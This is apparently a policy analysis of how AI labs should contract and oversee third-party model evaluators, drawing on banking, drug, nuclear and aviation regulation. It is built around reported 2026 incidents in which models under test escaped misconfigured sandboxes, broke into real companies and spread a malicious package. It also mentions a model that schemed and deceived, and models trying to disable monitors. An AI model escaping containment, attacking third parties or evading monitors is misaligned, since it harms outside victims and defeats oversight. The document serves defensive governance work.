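Some suppliers serve so many firms that supervising them one customer at a time makes little sense. Article 31 therefore lets European authorities designate a supplier as critical, based on the damage its failure would do, the importance of the firms that rely on it, and how hard it would be to replace. They designated the first 19 in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. A lead overseer can demand documents from a designated supplier, inspect its premises and recommend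 changes. If the supplier refuses to cooperate with an investigation, the overseer can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it refuses, for up to six months.

The supplier has 60 days to accept the overseer's recommendations or explain why it won't, and the overseer can publicise an inadequate explanation. As a last resort, national regulators can order financial firms to suspend or end their use of the service, so the strongest sanction is applied through the supplier's customers. The overseer can inspect sites outside the EU only if the supplier consents and the local authority does not object. These conditions would seriously limit inspections in AI testing, where the main labs are American and Irregular is Israeli.

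DORA also regulates work that closely resembles Irregular's. Larger financial firms must commission threat-led penetration tests, in which hired experts imitate real attackers against live systems, at least every three years. The testers need relevant expertise and either certification or adherence to a formal code of conduct. They must also provide an independent assessment of how they manage the risks of testing, and carry insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. The regulator validates the scope of each test beforehand. Banks have therefore accepted for some time that testers may be dangerous, even when humans carry out all the simulated attacks.

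Britain also relies on notice of individual contracts. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, has long asked firms to tell it about material outsourcing early enough for supervisors to raise concerns before the firm commits. A new rule will extend this duty to other important third-party arrangements on 18 March 2027. The PRA's *PS7/26* (2026) cites rising threats and firms' growing reliance on outside services as reasons for the wider reporting regime. *PS26/2* (2026), from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), adds that many of the incidents firms report begin at third parties.

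The new rule does not make clear how early a firm must give notice. The amended PRA text (2026) requires notice "when entering into, or significantly changing" a material arrangement, so a firm that sent its notice on the day it signed would arguably comply. The regulator would then have little chance to influence the decision. DORA's reference to a "planned" contract is clearer, although it does not set a number of days either.

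### Medicines: duties that move in writing

American drug regulation lets a client transfer duties to a contractor. A drug company that sponsors a clinical trial must choose qualified investigators, monitor the trial, keep records and report dangerous side effects. Under section 312.52 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the sponsor may transfer any or all of these obligations to a contract research organisation, a firm that runs trials for drug companies. The transfer must be in writing, and unless it covers every obligation, the document must describe each one the contractor takes on. Any obligation the document doesn't cover stays with the sponsor.

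A contractor that then fails to comply faces the same regulatory action as a sponsor would. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) learns about the arrangement in advance, because its regulations require the sponsor's application to name the contractor, identify the study and list the transferred duties. The trial can normally begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency puts the trial on hold.

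A sponsor could transfer all its duties and then ignore the trial. International guidelines on clinical trials partly address this risk by leaving ultimate responsibility for the quality and integrity of the data with the sponsor. But the sponsor still retains less responsibility than a bank does, and I doubt it would be wise to let a lab transfer all its duties to a small contractor. The default rule that unlisted duties stay with the sponsor is much more attractive. With a written list, Irregular would plainly have been responsible for the missing check on its network's isolation if the list included it, and Anthropic would have been if it didn't. The check might still not have happened, but there would be less room to argue about whose job it was.

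Under the drug rules, a sponsor that decides its drug presents an unreasonable and significant risk to trial participants must also stop the affected trials as soon as possible, and within five working days at most. It must notify the FDA, the ethics boards and every investigator who has ever taken part. Requiring labs to give similar warnings might have shortened AISI's tests of Mythos 5, which began just after Anthropic had found that model's earlier break-in, but only if Anthropic had warned AISI immediately.

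### Nuclear power: a client that understands the work

A client can't supervise work that it doesn't understand. Operators of nuclear sites in Britain hold a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). According to *LC 36*, ONR's guide for its inspectors, condition 36 of the licence, on organisational capability, requires the operator to maintain adequate financial and human resources to run the site safely. An operator would break this condition if it outsourced so much that nobody on its own staff could judge the site's safety, even if every contractor did excellent work.

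A client that meets the standard is usually called an intelligent customer. It keeps enough expertise to know what it needs and to specify, supervise and judge the contracted work. ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) gives inspectors separate guidance on this. ONR's definition of a contractor also includes the operator's intelligent-customer oversight. Operators must assess any organisational change that could affect safety before making it. The most significant proposals go to ONR, which can halt a change.

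In 1998, after a loss of power at the Dounreay nuclear site in Scotland, regulators audited the site and concluded that its operator had become too dependent on contractors and had weakened its own technical management. The operator had remained legally responsible throughout, but it was losing the people it needed to act on that responsibility.

The requirement's effect on a lab would depend on the test. Anthropic runs cyber evaluations itself, so it presumably employs people who could have examined Irregular's network. But it did not use them for this, and an inspector who only counted qualified staff would have been satisfied. In specialised biology or classified fields, a lab could not be expected to match the contractor's expertise, but it would still need someone who could ask what might go wrong and recognise an evasive answer.

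### Aviation: ValuJet flight 592

On 11 May 1996, a ValuJet DC-9 caught fire shortly after leaving Miami and crashed in the Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. The fire began in the cargo hold, which contained boxes of chemical oxygen generators, devices that supply passengers' emergency masks and become extremely hot when they go off. SabreTech, a maintenance contractor, had removed them from other ValuJet aircraft. Its mechanics had not fitted the plastic caps that prevent accidental firing, although the paperwork recorded them as fitted, and a clerk described the generators as empty. ValuJet staff loaded them even though the airline was not authorized to carry such hazardous materials.

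The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not punish anyone, published its report in 1997 and named three probable causes. SabreTech had failed to prepare, package and identify the generators properly, and ValuJet had failed to oversee its contract maintenance programme. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator, had failed to require smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of cargo hold. The board also criticised the FAA for not adequately monitoring ValuJet's supervision of its contractors.

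When the ValuJet plane crashed, American rules already made an airline primarily responsible for the airworthiness of its aircraft, whoever maintained them. ValuJet still did not supervise SabreTech properly. This is the best evidence among the four industries that keeping responsibility with the client achieves little unless somebody checks that the client acts on it. People relied on SabreTech's false paperwork, as they did on the isolation in Irregular's tests, although nobody had verified either precaution.

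The FAA could act against SabreTech directly because repair stations need their own certificates. Prosecutors could too, and a federal jury convicted the firm in 1999, although an appeals court threw out most of the counts two years later. But the investigation is the mechanism most relevant to AI. A single public body traced the boxes from SabreTech's workshop to ValuJet's aircraft, then examined the regulator responsible for overseeing both companies. METR's inquiry into the 2026 break-ins covers only Anthropic's, and no public body seems to have examined all four labs and Irregular together.

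### The four industries compared

| Industry | Who answers | Who hears beforehand | Whether the regulator can reach the contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | The financial firm, fully | The regulator, about planned contracts for critical functions in the EU and material arrangements in the UK | Directly for suppliers the EU designates as critical, and otherwise mainly through the client |
| Medicines | The contractor for duties listed in writing, the sponsor for the rest | The FDA, through the application for the trial | Yes, with the same action as against a sponsor |
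| Nuclear power | The site operator | ONR, about organisational changes with high safety significance | Mostly through the operator, though general safety law also binds contractors |
| Aviation | The airline, and the repair station for its own work | Nobody, for most individual contracts, though airlines now give the FAA a regularly updated list of contractors | Yes, through the repair station's certificate |

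The industries mostly agree that the client should answer for contracted work, though medicines are a partial exception. They differ more over how regulators should oversee the contractor. The FDA and the FAA can act against any contractor that takes on regulated duties or holds a certificate, whereas EU financial regulators reserve direct oversight for a few very large suppliers. Model testing has features of both situations. Irregular is tiny compared with Amazon Web Services, but four of the leading labs depended on it, so a regulator that looked only at a supplier's size would have missed it.

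### What would carry over to model testing

The easiest rule to borrow from drug regulation is a written list of the duties transferred to a contractor, with any unlisted duty staying with the lab. This adds almost no work, because the companies need to discuss who is responsible for what anyway. A duty to warn every other tester that holds the same model would also take little work, at least if labs keep a record of who has it. Drug sponsors already have to record every shipment of an experimental drug.

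A register of contractors would have shown before the break-ins that four labs relied on one firm. It would have to be confidential because thieves could use a public list of who holds reduced-safeguard models. Someone would also have to receive the register and understand it. A financial regulator can do this for banks because it already supervises them, but labs in many places have no equivalent supervisor, so a register might go unused.

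Prior notice needs more adaptation, because Irregular usually delivers its results within days and a 30-day wait before each test would make pre-release testing close to impossible. It would make more sense for a lab to give notice when it first engages a contractor, and again when the work becomes substantially more dangerous, for example when the contractor starts to receive models without filters or to connect tests to the internet. The regulator could then review the containment once, without reviewing each run.

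Banks need exit plans because customers have to reach their money every day. That reason applies less to AI labs, which can postpone a release if a tester shuts down. But a lab under commercial pressure may prefer to release without the test. If another qualified contractor exists, the lab would find it harder to use the tester's closure as an excuse.

Certification is further off, because tests for dangerous abilities change with every generation of models and an early certificate could easily make the wrong methods standard. Aviation regulators, by contrast, know what a competent repair looks like, and penetration testers have had professional codes for years. A narrower certificate for containment seems more realistic, because inspectors can check whether a network is isolated without agreeing on how to measure a model's abilities.

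### Whether small evaluators could bear it

The strongest objection to these requirements is that the contractors are too small to meet them. A bank's cloud supplier has compliance departments, while Irregular is a small firm and many other evaluators are nonprofits. If each had to admit auditors from every lab, answer to regulators in several countries and insure against a model breaking into a third party's systems, some would stop testing. The best-funded firms would remain, and the labs would depend on even fewer contractors. Rules written in response to the Irregular incidents could therefore make another shared failure more likely.

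I find this convincing against DORA's full regime for critical suppliers, and fairly convincing against compulsory insurance, since it is unclear what insurers would charge for a risk with so little history. It is much less convincing against retained responsibility, because that burden falls on the lab, which also pays most of the cost of keeping a register, giving notice and employing people who can judge the work. The Stack reports that Britain's FCA put the ongoing cost to in-scope firms of third-party reporting at no more than £120,000 a year. That figure comes from finance and may not transfer well, but it is tiny compared with what a leading lab spends on a model.

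Financial regulators also make allowances for small firms. The PRA exempts credit unions with less than £50 million in assets from its new notice rule, and DORA lets very small financial firms rely on an independent auditor whom the supplier appoints. Exemptions for evaluators should depend on the risk of the work rather than the size of the firm, because a small firm can hold a very dangerous model. An academic who asks a public model questions about chemistry needs no containment audit, but a firm that gives an unfiltered model hacking tools does, even if it has three employees. Labs could share the cost of one such audit, much as DORA allows financial firms to pool a penetration test of a common supplier.

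A subtler version of the objection is that liability would discourage outside testing. Much of this testing is voluntary, so a lab might bring it in-house to avoid paying for a contractor's mistakes. But the lab already answers for its own employees' negligence, and the ordinary tort rule reduces its liability when it outsources the same job. Retained responsibility removes that reduction without making outside testing riskier for the lab than equally careful testing by staff. However, if the lab cannot closely supervise an evaluator, it would be answering for mistakes it had little power to prevent. For the most dangerous tests, the lab could provide and check the isolated network itself while the evaluator designs and runs the test. The evaluator would then need neither a large security team nor insurance against the lab's network failing.

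## What a lab can secure by contract

When an evaluator runs a test on its own network, the lab controls that test mainly through the contract, which can set what the model may attack, who checks the network and how quickly the evaluator must report a problem. But a term helps only if the lab can find out whether the evaluator kept it. Irregular's customers already believed that their tests ran offline, and the tests would still have been connected if Irregular had promised this in writing.

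ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that a May workshop held by NIST, the American standards institute, identified a need for stronger contract provisions on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities. The workshop took place before the break-ins became public. The most detailed requirements from a lab came on 31 August, when Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. It has resumed outside cyber evaluations on that basis. Its post does not specify whether the practices are part of the contracts or what happens to a partner that breaks them.

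### Before the test

Security firms settle the scope of a job in a document called the rules of engagement before they attack a client's systems. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) recommends that AI testers do the same. It cites a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), none of which reported a pre-engagement stage. This is weak evidence of what testers do, because researchers may leave paperwork out of their papers.

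A scope clause prevents attacks on the wrong target. In an AI test, the clause has to apply to the model as well as to the contractor's staff, so Anthropic asks partners to state the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries in every prompt. Partners must phrase boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"), because a claim would be false if someone had misconfigured the network, while an instruction would still apply. The lab can check the wording by reading the prompts, but it can't be sure that the model will obey. OpenAI reports that in the British government's tests, the prompt named several systems as out of scope but did not explain how the models could use the internet.

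Isolation keeps a model's mistakes inside the test. Anthropic's default is a hardened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) whose only outside connection is to the interface the partner uses to reach the model. A partner that needs internet access must first work out with Anthropic whether it can reliably detect and halt runs that leave the agreed scope. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends a strict list of permitted addresses and a monitored gateway for any access a test requires.

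A configuration file is poor proof of isolation because it records only what the engineers intended. Anthropic therefore wants partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation. They should also have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. This could catch subtler faults than an open connection, such as the software flaw that let OpenAI's models escape in July. Partners must also confirm that each exercise can be solved, because a model given an impossible task often looks for a way around it.

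A lab could verify some of this without relying on the contractor's word. It could set up its own web address and require that the environment try to contact it at the start of every run. If a request arrived, the lab would know the network was open. If none arrived, either the network was closed or nobody ran the check, so the lab would still need the dated output from the contractor.

### During the test

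Live monitoring limits the damage when isolation fails. Anthropic asks partners to watch the model's reasoning, actions and network activity continuously, with a monitor that has been given the scope of the exercise. If a run leaves that scope, the monitor should alert a human and end the exercise.

OpenAI has published some evidence of how fast such monitoring can be. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the company replayed the Hugging Face incident through its new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the models escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay may make the system look better than it is, because OpenAI already knew what to look for. Stronger evidence comes from a real incident in September, when a model in training reached the internet through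 a misconfiguration. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. A client could also stage a harmless violation without warning and time the contractor's response.

Stop conditions specify in advance when a run must end, so that nobody has to decide under pressure. An obvious condition is contact with an outside address. The American guidance also calls for shutdown policies in case a monitor fails or someone tampers with it, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The client can ask for a log of every run that ended early and compare it with the transcripts.

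Badly chosen stop conditions can distort a test's results. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that in the British institute's cyber tests, raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved its performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the larger budget. A rule that stopped every long run would therefore make models look less capable than they are. Stopping only the runs that leave the test's scope would distort the results much less, because the test isn't meant to measure attacks on strangers.

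### After something goes wrong

An incident-notice clause lets the lab halt related tests and warn others who hold the same model. The notice period should start when the contractor discovers the problem, because an investigation can take weeks. Even a competent tester can be slow to give notice. The British institute stopped its tests on 28 July, but OpenAI didn't hear about its model's part in the incident until 3 August. A lab can check whether notice was prompt by comparing its date with that of the first alert in the contractor's logs.

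The clause should also cover near-misses, which NIST, NSA and CISA define as events that caused no incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The contractor would then have to report an open connection even if no model had used it. Anthropic's published practices for partners set no deadline for notice.

They also don't mention keeping evidence. Without a retention clause, the contractor may have deleted the logs by the time anyone needs them. Anthropic found its January incident in August, so 90 days would have been too short, and a year seems a sensible minimum. The client can check that the contractor is complying by asking for the logs of a randomly chosen old run. Logs of a break-in may contain stolen passwords or personal data, so the contract should also restrict who can read them and specify when the contractor must destroy them.

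An inspection right lets the client look for faults before they do harm. The client learns nothing unless it uses the right, so it makes sense for the contract to set a date for the first visit and require another after any major change to the network. A contractor with several customers may reasonably object to one lab's engineers seeing another lab's tests. In that case, the customers could agree on a single outside inspector.

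A subcontracting clause would require the contractor to get the lab's agreement before letting anyone else host the test or use the contractor's access. This keeps an unreleased model from reaching a firm the lab has never assessed. If the model runs on the lab's computers, the lab can partly check compliance through its access records, which show where requests come from.

An indemnity determines which party pays for claims, and insurance makes it more likely that the party can pay, which matters when the contractor is small. Neither has much direct effect on safety, although an insurer might require proof of isolation before covering the work. Asking for the insurance certificate isn't enough, because the policy may exclude deliberate intrusions and leave it unclear whether an attack by a model counts as one. A contractor might also want an indemnity from the lab, arguing that the lab built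 the model and knows how it behaves.

### What the other labs have adopted

OpenAI's playbook, published on 29 May, before the disclosures, deals with whether a test's results are valid. OpenAI asks evaluators to report the model, its tools, its safeguards and the harness, the software through which the model acts, and to check for broken tasks and for models that score well by exploiting a shortcut. These measures overlap with the terms above, although they were not designed to contain a model, because an unsolvable task can push a model to act outside its permitted limits as well as giving a misleading score.

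The topics of the review that OpenAI announced on 4 August are closer to contract terms. OpenAI said it would review how it identifies higher-risk evaluations, agrees on scope and assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. It also promised to look at isolation, credential handling, monitoring, stop conditions and incident notice. It is not clear what the review has changed for contractors.

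OpenAI has said more about its own systems. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI argues that developers should train frontier models with no live internet access. It describes several layers of isolation, which teams of its strongest models continually try to break. OpenAI could ask the same of its contractors, though a small evaluator would struggle to build it all.

Some of OpenAI's new external assessments avoid part of the problem because they take place inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will get access to internal models and systems. Assessors who work on OpenAI's computers have less need to promise that their own networks are secure.

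It is less clear what Google and Meta now require. Both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which has described its members' approaches to secure outside assessment (Frontier Model Forum, 2025), but that report came out a year before the break-ins became public.

### The retrospective right

Most incident clauses cover what happens in the client's own engagement. If a contractor finds a fault while testing for one lab, it may have no obligation to another lab whose tests used the same network months earlier. The commentary in SC Media proposes closing this gap with a dated record of every run, a duty to report faults in shared infrastructure, and a right to have old runs rechecked when a fault is discovered later.

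The record would identify the version of the environment, the actual network access, the permitted targets, and the model with its safeguards. It would also state whether customers shared the system and where the contractor keeps the evidence. The proposal would have the contractor report only material defects in systems that the client's runs passed through, because a duty to report every bug would send the client too many notices.

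Suppose a contractor carries out 40,000 runs for three labs between January and June. In September an engineer discovers that one version of the environment, in use from 3 to 19 March, had an open internet connection. The run records show that 2,600 runs used that version, 1,900 for the first lab and 700 for the second. The third lab had none, so the contractor can tell it that this fault did not affect its tests. The network logs of the 2,600 runs show that models contacted outside addresses in 11 of them, all for the second lab. That lab gets the 11 run numbers, the dates and the addresses, and can start looking for victims the same day. The first lab learns that its 1,900 runs were exposed but that the logs show no outside traffic from them, and it can ask to see those logs.

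Without these records, each lab would have to search all its transcripts for signs of trouble, as Anthropic did, and Anthropic still missed an incident. With a list from the contractor, Anthropic could have checked its search against the list and easily seen that the January runs were missing, if the list included them.

The record has to show the access the environment actually had. Irregular thought its environment was offline, so a record of the intended settings would have shown "no internet" for every run, and a search for exposed runs would have returned nothing. To record actual access, the contractor would have to test the connection at the start of each run and save the result. That test would also have revealed the fault, so much of the benefit of the retrospective right may come from the checks a contractor must run to honour it.

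### Replaying the Irregular failure

The table applies each term to the break-ins in Irregular's tests, assuming that the contractor kept the term and the client did its part.

| Term | Likely effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scope, given to the model as instructions | Might have prevented some break-ins | The models would have had an explicit limit, though they might have ignored it |
| A promise of isolation | None | Both sides already believed the tests were offline |
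| A connection test before each run | Prevention | It would have revealed the open connection before a model started |
| Live monitoring | Shorter incidents, or prevention if the monitor could block actions | The models worked for many steps before doing harm |
| Stop conditions | Shorter incidents, and perhaps no January attack | A run could have ended when its target failed |
| Incident notice | Shorter by days | Irregular could not report a fault that it had not found |
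| Evidence retention | A shorter investigation | Old runs would have been easier to reconstruct |
| Retrospective right | A shorter search for affected runs | Each lab could have asked for a list of its own |
| Inspection | Prevention if the inspector tested the network | A visit that only reviewed documents would have missed the fault |
| Limits on subcontracting | None | None of the companies has blamed a subcontractor |
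| Insurance and indemnity | None on the break-ins | They affect who pays afterwards |

The connection test is the clearest case because it is cheap and doesn't depend on how the model behaves. Scope is the hardest to judge. Mondaq's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds For Organizations Deploying AI Agents* notes that the prompts did not limit where the models could look. An instruction to stay off the internet might have stopped a model that treated its surroundings as possibly real, but a model that treated everything as simulated might have interpreted the instruction as not applying to a simulated internet.

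Checking beforehand that the exercise had a solution would have found nothing wrong in the January incident, because the target worked until the model broke it. A rule that ended the run when the target went down would have been more useful. The check might have helped in the most serious incident, since Mondaq reports that Claude Opus 4.7 targeted the real company after having difficulty reaching the simulated one.

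The malicious software package spread over about an hour, so a monitoring alert within 15 minutes, like the one in OpenAI's September incident, would have given someone a chance to remove it early. A monitor that blocked the upload would have prevented the harm.

A notice deadline would have saved only a few days, and it would have had to bind the labs too. The warning took six days to pass from Anthropic through Irregular to OpenAI, and a 24-hour limit for each company would have cut that to at most two. But the earliest known break-in was in January, so most of the delay came from nobody noticing the break-ins.

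### The limits of a contract

The organisations that the models broke into had no contract with Irregular or the labs. A contract generally binds only the parties to it, and outsiders can usually enforce a term only if it was meant to benefit them. Labs and contractors could add a short clause giving that right to anyone whose systems a model enters during a test, but neither side has much reason to expose itself to more lawsuits.

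Victims also depend on someone to notify them. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a security vendor's co-founder complains that the American guidance is written for labs and claims that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach. He sells products to potential victims and is a little unfair to the guidance, which includes a practice on coordinating with affected parties. But he is right that it is voluntary and gives victims nothing to enforce.

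Public authorities can act without being party to the contract. ITPro reports that California has sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general calls a loss of control in 80 incidents, including the one at Hugging Face. Thallam (2026) argues in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* that the testing failures came from faulty environments that long-standing security standards could have prevented, and suggests that Congress could require companies to report incidents. Such a legal duty would apply regardless of what the lab and its contractor had agreed.

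Outsiders also can't judge terms they can't read. Labs do not publish their full testing contracts, and in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) one company preferred not even to name the organisations that evaluate its models. OpenAI has released some excerpts, and Apollo has summarised its new terms with OpenAI (thezvi, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*), though the summary mostly covers what Apollo may publish. Labs have a fair reason to hide prices and network details. But Anthropic published its containment practices without obvious harm, so other labs could publish theirs and state which contractors have accepted them.

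Publishing the terms would still not show that anyone keeps them. A contractor in a hurry could run the connection test once and copy the result into every record. A lab can make this harder by supplying a new code that the test must return on each run, and by staging violations without warning. Someone at the lab also has to read the results. Before July, Anthropic generally reviewed only samples of evaluation transcripts after the fact, and it concedes that third-party evaluations were the main gap in its own security work.

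The lab's deadlines may also leave too little time for the checks it demands. Irregular usually has only a few days to deliver its results, while Anthropic wants partners to test the sandbox at length before they begin an evaluation. A contractor could do much of this testing between releases and repeat only the quick checks for each run, provided it had not changed the environment. But Anthropic wants the model under test to try to escape the sandbox, and the contractor can't start that test until the new model arrives. Testing with an older model would find some faults early, though perhaps not those that only a more capable model could exploit.

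A better contract would count time towards the deadline only after the environment had passed its checks, and would pay the contractor for the time the checks took. A failed check would then delay the lab's results, so the lab would also need someone with the authority to accept the delay. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that the American guidance calls for evaluations to begin only when an organisation's leadership is satisfied with the risk. If the executive who gives that approval is also responsible for the release date, the contractor will probably still feel pressure to hurry.

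## Control over a contractor and independence from the client

A lab that has to answer for a contractor's mistakes has good reason to supervise the contractor closely. It will want to approve the network, watch the test and be able to stop it. But if others will use the contractor's findings to judge the lab, the lab is supervising its own examiner and could use almost any power over the test to influence the result.

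The conflict between control and independence arises only when a lab cites a contractor's results as an outside check, for instance in a system card, and not when it hires extra capacity for its own planning. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) lists confirmation among the purposes of outside assessment. In confirmation, an assessor examines how the developer ran its own tests and whether the evidence supports its conclusions. The same report leaves developers to choose when to bring assessors in and how deeply to involve them, which is awkward for confirmation because the developer then decides how thoroughly its own work is checked.

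### Running a test safely and deciding what it finds

The lab is responsible for harm that a test does to other people, but not for the tester's conclusions, so it has no comparable reason to control those conclusions. In principle, the lab could control the network, the passwords and the emergency stop, and let the tester decide what to test, how to score it and what to publish.

A lab can impose most safety precautions on an evaluator without affecting the findings. For example, it can require a connection test before every run without knowing what the run measures. But some precautions, such as the emergency stop, do affect the findings. Suppose an evaluator runs 200 tests of whether a model will try to disable its monitors, and the model tries in 20 of them. The lab's safety system halts 15 of those 20 runs. If the evaluator counts only the runs that finished, the measured rate drops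 from 10% to under 3%, even though nobody meant to hide anything. The evaluator can avoid this by keeping the records of halted runs and including those runs in the count.

Monitoring is harder to separate from the findings. If a monitor reads the model's reasoning, whoever reads its alerts also sees the test questions, and a lab that knows the questions could train its next model on them, even by accident. *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* mentions non-logging guarantees, under which a lab would keep no record of what the evaluator sends, as a way to protect a test's integrity. But a lab without records can't reconstruct a break-in months later. As a compromise, the lab could watch only the traffic that crosses the edge of the network, while the evaluator or an outside custodian keeps the transcripts and opens them after an incident. AISI's staff caught their July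 incident through ordinary network monitoring, so this approach would catch some serious failures, but it would be slower to catch a model that is still planning an attack.

Vetting has a similar problem. A lab may refuse to supply a reduced-safeguard model, or reject a member of the evaluator's team, because it is worried about theft. It could also cite theft when it wants to avoid an unwelcome question or a known critic. Outsiders usually can't tell which motive is the real one, but they could ask if the evaluator were free to publish the refusal.

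Hosting the most dangerous tests at the lab would make the evaluator somewhat less independent. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who controlled the design of a test, but not the computers, data, funding and model access behind it, were only partially independent at best. The sample is small, and METR and AISI have far more resources than most of those projects, but they also depend on something the provider can withdraw.

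Better technology might reduce this drawback. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes running tests on hardware that protects data while the computer is using it, with an interface that lets evaluators study a model's internal workings without seeing its parameters. The proposal mainly aims to protect the lab's trade secrets. An evaluator would also want the hardware to hide the test from the lab.

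### The parts of independence

Adan and colleagues call an evaluation independent when evaluators can use their own judgement about methods and conclusions, and communicate their findings, without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure provider. They also require that evaluators be able to repeat their tests and keep working over time. In practice, independence depends on who selects the evaluator, who pays them, who grants access, who may publish and who can end the relationship.

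The table rates four kinds of evaluator on each part of their independence from the lab. METR appears twice because it has worked both as an occasional visitor and as an embedded evaluator, with the same funding in both roles.

| Part | Irregular, a paid security firm | METR as a visiting non-profit | AISI, a government institute | METR embedded at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Low: the lab chooses | Low: the lab chooses | Partial: the state sets it up, but each lab decides whether to cooperate | Low: the lab chooses |
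| Payment | Low: the lab pays | High: donors pay | High: the government pays | High: donors pay |
| Access | Low: the lab decides | Low: the lab decides | Low: the lab decides | Partial: the lab decides, but access is broad and continuing |
| Publication | Low: it held back its incident report for its customers | Partial: it publishes, but only about what the lab has shown it | Partial: it reports to the lab before release and publishes some work | High: the lab can require only narrow redactions |
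| Ending the relationship | Low: the lab can leave and take its fees | Partial: the lab can stop inviting it, but its income continues | Partial: the lab can stop cooperating, but the institute continues | Partial: the lab can withdraw access, but its income continues |

METR and AISI largely avoid depending on the labs for money, the problem that tends to get the most attention, but they still need the labs for access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* quotes her asking what they avoid saying as a result. A non-profit that charges nothing could feel this pressure as strongly as a paid firm, because it can't do its work without access.

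The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has written a standard for independent evaluation called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard allows donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He adds that its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard can't address evaluators' hope of future access. In his invented example, an evaluator writes a favourable report after the company offers him a job at four times his salary.

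Bak-Coleman's earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), traces the personal ties between these organisations. For example, METR's former chief operating officer sits on its board and was also a founding adviser at Transluce, another evaluator. Because this tie is between two evaluators rather than an evaluator and a lab, it is little evidence of whether METR would be lenient with Anthropic. It matters more if one evaluator is to check the other's work.

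There is also evidence that dependent evaluators will publish bad news. In 2025 Apollo advised Anthropic against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived so often, and Anthropic published the advice in the system card. But the public sees only the findings that are published despite the pressure on evaluators, so it is very hard to estimate how often they hold back.

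### The Hugging Face report and the September pledges

After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, investigate at its offices. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, so OpenAI presumably paid nothing for the report. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI gave the investigators two days at first and six in the end. They had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. The public still learned a good deal about the scale of the attack from the report, but the investigators' financial independence did not let them decide how long they had to investigate.

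In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company. Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would follow, and spoke of "employee-like access". Six days later, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories ask labs to use several evaluators, each with full editorial control. They also say a lab should not own or govern its evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the evaluators' findings.

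On the same day, Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. That seems to break the letter's condition on other business. Under Anthropic's own criteria, published in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), an evaluator shouldn't hold equity in the lab or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is big enough that it may well pass that weaker test.

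### The October dismissals

Embedded evaluators learn a lot from talking to staff, who work for the lab. On 1 October OpenAI said it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information, including in work that involved an outside evaluator, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. All three, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, worked on safety or alignment. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation.

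Two of the three researchers say OpenAI linked their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, orally and without details, that it had dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes his reply that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

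Wang gives a different account in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). She says that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email, and that she had been unable to get the IT department to remove access she no longer needed. The three also wrote an open letter, and Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports their claim that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives.

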